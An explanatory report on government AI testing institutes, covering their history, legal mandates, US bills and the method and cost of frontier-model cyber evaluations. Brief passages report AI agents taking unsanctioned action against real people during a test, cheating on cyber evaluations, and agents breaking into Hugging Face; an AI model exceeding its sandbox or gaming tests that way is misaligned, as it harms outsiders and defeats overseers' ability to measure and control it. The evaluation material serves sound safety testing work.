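# Government AI safety testing institutes: what they cost, who pays, and how they choose what to test

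## What government AI testing institutes are and how they began

A government AI testing institute is a public body that mainly tests advanced AI models and advises on the results. Most were first called "AI safety institutes", and people still use that name for the whole group. The UK and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India, Australia and the European Union have followed, some by creating new organisations and others by giving the job to existing ones. The institutes mostly test frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of these models.

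The institutes mainly run evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do, what it will do, or how well safeguards can stop it. They also do research, advise governments and help write technical standards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does most of this work. It tests leading models before and after release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and both conducts and funds research. Its research topics include how models help cyberattackers and how people can keep control of a model that does not behave as intended.

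CAISI, the US federal testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the longer name the centre took in autumn 2026, lists duties that lean towards national security and trade. The centre evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, compares American models with those of rival countries, and looks for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the US government considers burdensome, which AISI does not list among its duties.

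The centre also works on standards, which is slower. On 24 November 2026, it used NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to ask for public comments on draft guidance for uplift studies, which are experiments that compare people doing a task with and without AI help.

An institute usually cannot license or ban a model. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, offers a comparison with cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. An AI testing institute tests models, often on loan from their developers, and sometimes publishes the results, but it usually does not set national standards. Ministers or legislators may use their own powers to act on the results, but the institute can influence them only through its findings and contacts. The EU's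 AI Office is the exception, because it also enforces the bloc's AI Act.

### From one taskforce to a network

The history starts in April 2023, when the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the country's COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Testing was only part of the original plan, as ministers also wanted the money to build British capability and spread the use of AI. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and focused mainly on evaluating risks. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, still chairs AISI.

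In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute the same week and placed it in NIST. The British institute started with the taskforce's existing team. According to progress notes on its blog, it had begun pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of models before the public can use them, by February 2024 and had more than 30 technical researchers by May. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and by the end of the year they had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

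Other governments adopted similar names but organised their institutes differently. Japan put its institute inside an existing agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea put its institute in a state electronics laboratory. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. India planned a hub-and-spoke network with universities and other partners. Comparing the size of institutes between countries can be misleading, because a "new institute" can mean a hundred new posts or just a new name for an existing laboratory.

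The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. It first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries, including Kenya but not India. By February 2026 it had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests and compare methods. An exercise in July 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026.

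The two oldest institutes have also changed their names, the American one twice. In February 2025 the UK government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and narrowed the institute's remit. On 3 June 2025 (Carvao, 2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

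On 29 September 2026, President Trump directed the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the American institute's third name. The exact date of the change is uncertain, but it was probably within two weeks of the order, since the new name appeared by 12 October in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

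Little else seems to have changed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the order gives super intelligence the definition that US law already gives artificial intelligence, and that agencies still mix the two terms. The centre's published duties match those of June 2025 almost word for word, apart from the new vocabulary. From here on, "CAISI" refers to the American centre because it is the shorter and more familiar name, though Canada's institute uses the same initials.

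| Country | Parent ministry or department | Founded | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 (taskforce: April 2023) | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute from February 2025 |
| US | Department of Commerce, through NIST | Announced November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute; CAISI from June 2025; CAISSI by 12 October 2026 |
| EU | European Commission, communications and technology directorate | January 2024 | European AI Office |
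| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through its IT promotion agency | February 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | Ministry of Digital Development and Information | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, designated as the Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | November 2024 | Korea AI Safety Institute |
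| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025 | Australian AI Safety Institute |

### One evaluation, step by step

An institute that wants to know whether a new model makes hacking easier must first choose a specific risk, because the general question is too broad to test. For example, testers might check whether the model can break into a small company's neglected web server with no human help. This test specifies an attacker, a target and a harm, but it leaves out other risks, such as whether the model could write a convincing email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. Readers of the results have to keep such omissions in mind. CAISI's published duties guide this choice towards "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity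 listed first.

Next the engineers build the task. They set up a mock server on an isolated network (a sandbox), leave a security flaw in its login page, and hide a file containing a random string of characters behind the login page. The model gets a command line on a neighbouring machine and one instruction, to find the string. Security specialists call this a capture-the-flag challenge. Testers like the format because a short program can check the answer. A human expert should solve the task first, to prove that it has a solution and to time it, since solving a puzzle that takes an expert five minutes means much less than solving one that takes a day. The engineers should also write a new flaw, because the model's training data may include an old puzzle and its solution.

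Besides testing whether a model can carry out a single break-in, AISI builds simulations in which the model must chain many steps into a full attack. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on the multi-step simulations. An institute that used only the smaller challenges might have underestimated the change.

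The third step is getting access to the model. If the model is already on sale, the institute can pay to use it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the institute can test one without buying access. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its public release in June 2026. Testing before release depends on the developer's consent. Both AISI and CAISI work through voluntary arrangements with companies, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the US executive order of June 2026 only "encourages" 30 days of early access. For the server task, testers would ideally want a version of the model without its usual refusals, because a refusal to attack the server would show them something about the model's safeguards but very little about its skill.

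The institute then runs the test. Most of the skill is in elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing time to get a model to show its full ability. A model might fail at the login page with a bare prompt and a limit of twenty commands, but get through with a vulnerability scanner, a file for its own notes and several hours of computing. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that evaluators need to let recent models use many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, to understand what those models can do in cyber tasks. Failing a test with few tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

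Chance also affects the result, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If it finds the string in six runs out of ten, the measured success rate is 60%, but a standard 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 83%. Sixty successes in a hundred runs would narrow the interval to roughly 50% to 69%, but the runs would cost ten times as much. The sandbox also has to contain the model. In 2026 AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

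The last step is to interpret and report the results. Someone has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did, before anyone trusts the score. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In the server task, the model might have found the string in a backup file that an engineer forgot to delete. If it did so in two of its six successes, only four show the skill being tested. Some of the failures may also be misleading, if a tool crashed halfway through.

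Even a clean score needs careful wording, because real companies may have alarms and staff who notice an intruder, and the mock server has neither. The institute could defensibly report that the model can exploit this type of flaw on an undefended server in about four out of ten attempts, and compare that result with those of earlier models and human experts. Deciding whether to tell a minister that the model is dangerous takes judgement as well as the score. The report may go to the developer, to officials or to the public, but institutes do not always publish their work. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why.

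### Four budget terms

In the United States, an authorization is a law that creates a programme or permits spending on it, without providing the money. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passed the bill, the centre would have a firmer legal basis but no additional money.

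The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that different committees draft and that usually provides funds for one year. The amounts authorized and appropriated often differ, and Congress can appropriate half of what it authorized, or nothing. Congress can also fund a body that has no founding statute, as was the case with CAISI when the committee voted. CAISI gets about $10 million a year.

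The US financial year begins on 1 October, and Congress regularly fails to pass appropriations by then. A stopgap law called a continuing resolution then keeps agencies running, mostly at last year's funding level. It usually bars new programmes too, so it hurts a growing institute more than a stable one. An institute that planned to double its testing staff in October has to wait, even if its authorization permits the expansion. If Congress passes neither an appropriation nor a continuing resolution, most of the agency's work stops.

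In Britain, the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at once in a spending review, and each department then divides its share among its own bodies. Parliament still votes on the money every year but almost never refuses it, so in practice AISI negotiates its budget with its parent department, which in turn negotiates with the Treasury. A review also separates day-to-day spending, such as salaries, from capital spending, such as computers. Departments cannot freely use capital money to pay wages, so an institute may get funds for a large computer and still lack the engineers to use it.

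## Choosing the mandate and the legal footing

A testing institute's mandate is the set of tasks and powers its government gives it. Its legal footing is the source of that mandate, which can be a statute, an executive order or just a minister's decision. Together, the two determine whether anyone can make a company hand over a model, who decides what the institute publishes, and who can hire or fire its head.

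### Four places to put an institute

Britain made AISI a directorate of its science and technology ministry. This needed no new law, so ministers could announce the taskforce and turn it into a permanent institute only seven months later. The staff work alongside the officials who write AI policy and can brief ministers without going through another agency. But ministers can undo the arrangement just as easily. In February 2025 they changed the institute's name and narrowed its remit without a vote in Parliament. AISI cannot compel a developer to provide a model. The department makes the final decision on publication, subject to any confidentiality terms AISI has agreed with the developer.

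The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties and make the institute an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. The government postponed the bill and had not published it by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether ministers still intend to legislate.

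The United States placed its centre, CAISI, within NIST, a standards agency. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and it writes its standards with industry, so a company has less reason to fear that a bad test result will lead to a penalty. NIST's laboratories also have their own review procedures for publications, which give findings some protection from political editing. But standards work is slow, and NIST is organisationally distant from the intelligence agencies that know most about foreign hackers and weapons programmes. CAISI has no more power than AISI to make a company provide a model for testing. The Commerce Secretary oversees NIST and can change CAISI's tasks with a press release.

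The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and has enforcement powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model and demand access, including to source code. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce the risk or, as a last resort, to take the model off the EU market. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce.

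A right of access is most useful when a company would otherwise refuse. It also makes companies more guarded, because a developer that could be fined will probably consult its lawyers before sharing an embarrassing result. The office has to gather evidence that would survive a challenge in court, which takes longer than writing a briefing for a minister. It also has less power over models that developers have not yet released in Europe, whereas AISI and CAISI have concentrated much of their effort on testing models before deployment.

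Japan's institute is a hub within the government's IT promotion agency. It coordinates the AI safety work of ministries and public research bodies, which keep their own responsibilities. It publishes guides to evaluation but does not regulate. Japan's 2025 AI law sets no penalties for developers, so the institute relies on their cooperation. A hub is cheap and can borrow specialists whom a new body would take years to recruit. But it can end up with little testing capacity of its own, and it may have to wait for several ministries to agree before it says anything controversial.

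| Model | Who can compel access | Who decides on publication | Who appoints the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: directorate in a ministry | Nobody | The department, within agreements with developers | Ministers chose the chair; the department appoints the director |
| US: centre in a standards agency | Nobody | Formally NIST and the Commerce Department; since June 2026, reportedly, White House officials | The Commerce Department |
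| EU: regulator | The Commission, backed by fines | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | The Commission |
| Japan: coordinating hub | Nobody | The institute and its host agency, in consultation with ministries | The host agency |

A government that wants its first test results within a year should probably start with a directorate, because it can set one up without legislation. Powers of compulsion make more sense for a large market such as the EU than for a small country, because a developer could avoid a small country's law by not selling its model there. In all four cases, though, written rules for publishing results and dismissing the head protect the institute's independence more than its location does. CAISI has had neither kind of rule in statute, and its mandate has changed several times since 2025.

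### How the American mandate changed

When Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, he also changed its purpose. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that the centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". The Commerce Department said the centre would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. The centre kept much of the institute's technical work, but the department dropped the general language about safety from its description.

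The White House gave the centre more tasks in July 2025 in its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for the whole government. The plan called for the centre to evaluate frontier models with their developers for national security risks, examine foreign models for vulnerabilities, and help other agencies run their own evaluations. It also called for the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". The plan was a policy document, so it could not provide money for this work.

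In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's head and lost the job four days later. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, described the episode in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, but the letter contains no direct evidence of the motive. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, replaced Burns the same month.

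At about that time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce official cited in a report by The Information that Reuters relayed in October. The two were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If the account is right, the White House had a role in the centre well before the public knew.

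On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). It gave this job to the Treasury Secretary and to the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity.

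Those three would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd does not name CAISI among those leading the process, although it was already testing models for hacking ability. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was doing.

Within a week, administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman told the paper only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the report, added that the centre would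 probably continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

It is not entirely clear how much stopped. Khanna's complaint in an August letter was fairly narrow: the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. He also quoted a joint preliminary assessment by CAISI and AISI, published in July, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST also released its draft guidance on uplift studies in November. The pause therefore did not cover everything. It may have applied mainly to the centre's own reports on particular models, although the Associated Press described a broader pause in November.

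Fall left in July, after three months. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reported that the Commerce Department confirmed the departure without explaining it, and that Axios's sources said Fall had resigned. Khanna's letter also first calls it a resignation, but later refers to reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of the centre.

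In October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the site that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary. By November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described a looser arrangement in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre was still formally part of the Commerce Department.

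### Lost independence or more influence

Critics of the new reporting line fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. They worry that this could affect decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, hoped that nonpartisan experts would be able to do the work. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence, and perhaps money.

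The second argument is stronger than it may sound, because officials who decide how to respond to a dangerous model do need to hear from the people who tested it. By the summer the Commerce Department was no longer making the main decisions on frontier models, and the June order had given the classified testing to other agencies. A centre that stayed at a distance might have kept its independence but produced results that nobody used. Johnson reported in July that the White House had come to treat CAISI as one of its main ways to judge whether a new model was a large step up in capability.

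However, the evidence of harm to the centre's independence is more concrete. Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who ordered the pause in publication, and the October plan would have made senior CAISI staff report to him. More money is still only a hope, because Congress would have to provide it. Both readings could be true, since an institute can gain influence over the president's decisions while losing the ability to tell the public anything unwelcome. A good test would be whether the centre can publish an unfavourable evaluation of a leading American model while its officials report to the White House.

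Members of both parties objected to the pause, for somewhat different reasons. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role and the effort to secure critical infrastructure, but asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

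Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August and asked for answers by 1 September. He asked why the two directors had left, why documents about the centre's testing agreements with companies had been removed, and why its reports had been blocked. He also asked whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda, as the Action Plan had instructed. Budd wrote to the White House about the centre and Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department, seven weeks apart, which suggests that even Congress was unsure who was in charge of it.

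### Three bills that would put the centre into law

Three proposals before Congress in 2026 would give the centre a founding statute. The simplest is H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously on 25 June. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the centre inside NIST, give it seven duties and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The director could sign voluntary agreements with developers for both classified and unclassified evaluations, a wider role than Lutnick described in 2025. The bill expressly denies the director any power to regulate.

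H.R. 9363 would also let the director, who runs the tests, publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", though the Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director. NIST's normal review procedures would apply where practicable, and the centre could not release a company's information without its consent. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the current level. But the section would expire five years after enactment, so if the bill became law in early 2027, the section would lapse several months before fiscal 2032 ended.

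The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a California Republican and a Massachusetts Democrat, proposes a much broader mandate. It would give the centre 27 duties, including testing foreign models, labelling AI-generated content and listing occupations that need more trained workers. The most important new duty is to license independent auditors, who would check whether the developers of the largest models manage catastrophic risks adequately. The centre would receive the audits and could refer violations to the Attorney General. Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents to the centre within 15 days.

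These duties would move the centre some way towards the European approach, although it still could not require companies to provide models for it to test. The draft would also bar any government from regulating a company using information that the company shared with the centre under the centre's listed duties, yet those duties include reviewing audits and referring matters for enforcement. Congress would have to clarify when the ban applies, or companies might challenge enforcement cases for relying on protected information.

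The draft authorizes $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, a total of $300 million. H.R. 9363 authorizes $120 million over six years. Under the draft, the director could also charge fees to licensed auditors and to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and spend the money without a further appropriation. Fees could protect the centre from budget cuts, but they would also make it partly dependent on the companies it examines. The section would expire after three years. The draft places the centre under the Commerce Secretary but doesn't require it to stay in NIST.

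The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (Young and Cantwell, 2026) is a Senate version, S. 3952, from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell. Its centre would mainly help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI systems. Most of the centre's 17 functions also appear in the Great American draft. The centre would also have a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups, which NIST's director would consult at least every quarter. The section on the centre specifies no amount of funding and adds no enforcement power. Under that section, only the company and the centre could access a company's confidential material, but NIST's director could release combined, anonymised data.

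| | Great American AI Act | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Commerce Department | NIST | NIST |
| Listed duties | 27 | 7 | 17 |
| Authorized sum | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | None in the section on the centre |
| Powers over developers | Receives audits and incident reports; refers cases for enforcement | None | No new ones |
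| Publication | Summaries of audit findings; company information only with consent | At the director's discretion; company information only with consent | Guidelines and anonymised data |
| Expiry | 3 years after enactment | 5 years after enactment | None in the section on the centre |
| Status | Discussion draft; frontier rules introduced separately as H.R. 9925 | Approved in committee, June 2026 | Introduced in the Senate |

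None of the three proposals gives the director a fixed term or limits the grounds for dismissal in its provisions on the centre. A Commerce Secretary could therefore still remove a new director after four days. The two House proposals do formalise the influence that supporters of the White House arrangement want, by entitling the director to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This seems better than an informal reporting line, because the centre can advise the White House without being under its control.

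None of the three has become law. Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page draft on 4 June to collect comments before introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Their FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, covers audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

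In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) linked the request to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

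Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) points out that any AI law would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. The veto is probably a bigger obstacle to compulsory audits than to a bill like H.R. 9363, which has support from both parties and imposes nothing on companies.

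### Signs that a mandate is failing

An institute is in trouble when its government keeps adding tasks without adding money. CAISI took on more tasks in June and July 2025, and the bills would add others. At the June committee session, according to Roll Call, Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and admitted that nobody yet knew the right figure. The chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher sum but did not want it to endanger the bill. When the government adds a task, an institute's head can at least ask which old one it is willing to drop. If it won't drop any, the institute will probably do several of them badly.

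Secrecy is harder to judge, because an institute has good reasons to withhold some results, such as instructions for an attack that still works or a company's trade secrets. A general ban on publishing is a warning sign if it is imposed from outside the institute with no public end date, as the reported pause of June 2026 was. A founding document could reduce the risk of unjustified secrecy by requiring a public summary of each evaluation within a set period, unless the institute's head gives written reasons for withholding it. The institute could still keep results secret, but its head would have to take responsibility for each decision.

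Vacant posts are the easiest sign to see. An acting director who also runs the parent agency has limited time for the institute and little authority to defend it in a dispute with the White House. By early November, CAISI had been without a permanent head for more than three months. The two House proposals would give the Commerce Secretary three months to appoint the first director under the new law. They would also require a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget, goals, measures of success and staffing gaps, so that legislators could notice a shortage before the next resignation.

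## What one evaluation costs

The cost of a single evaluation varies enormously. One attempt at one small hacking task may cost a few dollars in computing. A careful test of a frontier model on a hundred hard tasks can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not including pay for the people who wrote the tasks.

An institute pays some of these costs once, when it builds the test, and others every time it tests a new model. Suppose a test costs $500,000 to build and $20,000 to run. Evaluating a single model would cost $520,000, but the average would fall to $45,000 per model if the institute used the test on twenty.

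| Cost driver | To build the test | For each new model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written tasks | Writing and checking the tasks | Repairing faulty tasks and replacing easy ones |
| Human baselines | Paying experts to attempt the tasks | Little, unless the tasks change |
| Elicitation labour | Writing general-purpose tools | Adapting prompts and tools, reading transcripts |
| Computing | Trial runs | Tokens, and sometimes rented processors |
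| Laboratory uplift studies | Study design, ethics and safety approval | Participants, laboratory time, supervision |
| Secure facilities | Isolated networks and access controls | Monitoring, and investigating incidents |

### Tasks and human baselines

AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag puzzles, which are cheap because others have already written them. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved on because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring that protects real networks. AISI now builds multi-step simulations called cyber ranges, which have several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Engineers have to design and debug the whole range before a model can attempt it.

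Tasks also need upkeep. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a set of 170 tasks in March 2025, most of them in software. When it released *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) ten months later, it had removed 15 tasks, updated 53 and added 73. Some old tasks had confusing instructions or scoring errors, and others were too easy to cheat on. In May 2026 METR warned that even the new set could not reliably measure models that can complete tasks longer than 16 hours. Evaluators rarely publish what they pay for a task, so a new institute would do best to commission a few and use their average price to estimate the cost of a full set.

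A human baseline shows how long a task takes a skilled person, or whether a skilled person can do it at all. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average. It uses only the times of those who succeed, so failed attempts raise the cost without producing usable times. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, drew on 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or as many as 568 hours of work. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* roughly estimates that a British cybersecurity expert charges $125 to $190 an hour. At those rates, a 568-hour baseline would cost about $71,000 to $108,000 in fees.

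Long tasks are the hardest to baseline, probably in part because of the cost. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. A claim that a model can do "a day's work" may therefore rest on an estimate of how long the work takes.

### The cost of a run

Once the test exists, a simple formula gives the cost of using it on one model:

Run cost = (tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token) + (staff hours × hourly cost)

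As an illustration, an evaluation with 100 tasks and 10 attempts at each has 1,000 attempts. If each attempt uses 50 million tokens, the model processes 50 billion tokens in total. At $5 per million tokens, the computing costs $250,000. If the institute limits each attempt to 5 million tokens, the cost falls to $25,000.

Staff costs depend much less on the token limit. Three people working for two weeks at $100 an hour would add $24,000 in either case, which is about a tenth of the larger bill but half of the smaller one. Two weeks is realistic. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, about 1,000 runs should in theory take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to set up access to the model, try prompts and tools on a small practice set, and restart runs when the software breaks. Several people then check the runs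 where the model may have cheated.

The example's $250 per attempt is a high estimate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with Irregular, reports an average of around $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. At $10 each, a thousand attempts would cost $10,000. Many attempts probably end well before the limit, and model providers often charge much less for text that a model rereads than for new text. Irregular's costs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

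An institute can treat the formula's result as an upper limit on the cost and run a small pilot to get a better estimate. The pilot should include some of the hardest tasks, because *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that costs from a sample of tasks may not match those of a full run.

Published costs for well-known benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) vary just as widely. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 costs for three frontier models on software benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) covers a broader range, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models on the same tests.

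| Test | What the price covers | Computing cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber tasks | One attempt at one task | About $10 on average | AISI |
| Commit0 | 54 programming tasks | $64–$674 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software repairs | $715–$935 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 software repairs | $641–$2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
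| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| HAL | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

MLE-Bench and PaperBench cost more partly because the agent needs rented processors for its experiments, an expense that the formula leaves out. Grading PaperBench with another AI model adds $66 per paper. Both estimates are based on models from 2024 and early 2025, so a current model could cost much more or much less.

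Apart from AISI's figure, these prices cover a single attempt at each task. Eight attempts per task would raise HAL's $40,000 to about $320,000. But most agents cost much less to test than the worst cases. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800.

Spending more on an evaluation doesn't always get better performance from a model. On a web-browsing test, one combination of model and software tools cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. An institute that spends too little on elicitation labour may spend more on tokens as a result.

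### What a low token limit can hide

In the illustrative example, cutting the token limit from 50 million to 5 million reduces the computing bill by 90%. *More compute, more capability*, a research briefing AISI published in early July 2026, shows how such a cut can affect the result.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults, and recorded how many tasks models had solved at each level of token use. The main experiment covered six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. When the record of a model's work grew too long, the model summarised it and carried on. It could also submit new answers up to 999 times.

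Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. For hacking, the team reused earlier AISI results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and for five models on The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million. These tests always included feedback on whether the model had succeeded. This helps the model, but a real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

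AISI expressed the hacking results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Frontier models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The low limit also made progress look slower. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a high limit. About 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only after 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million. In a separate study of two cyber ranges, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

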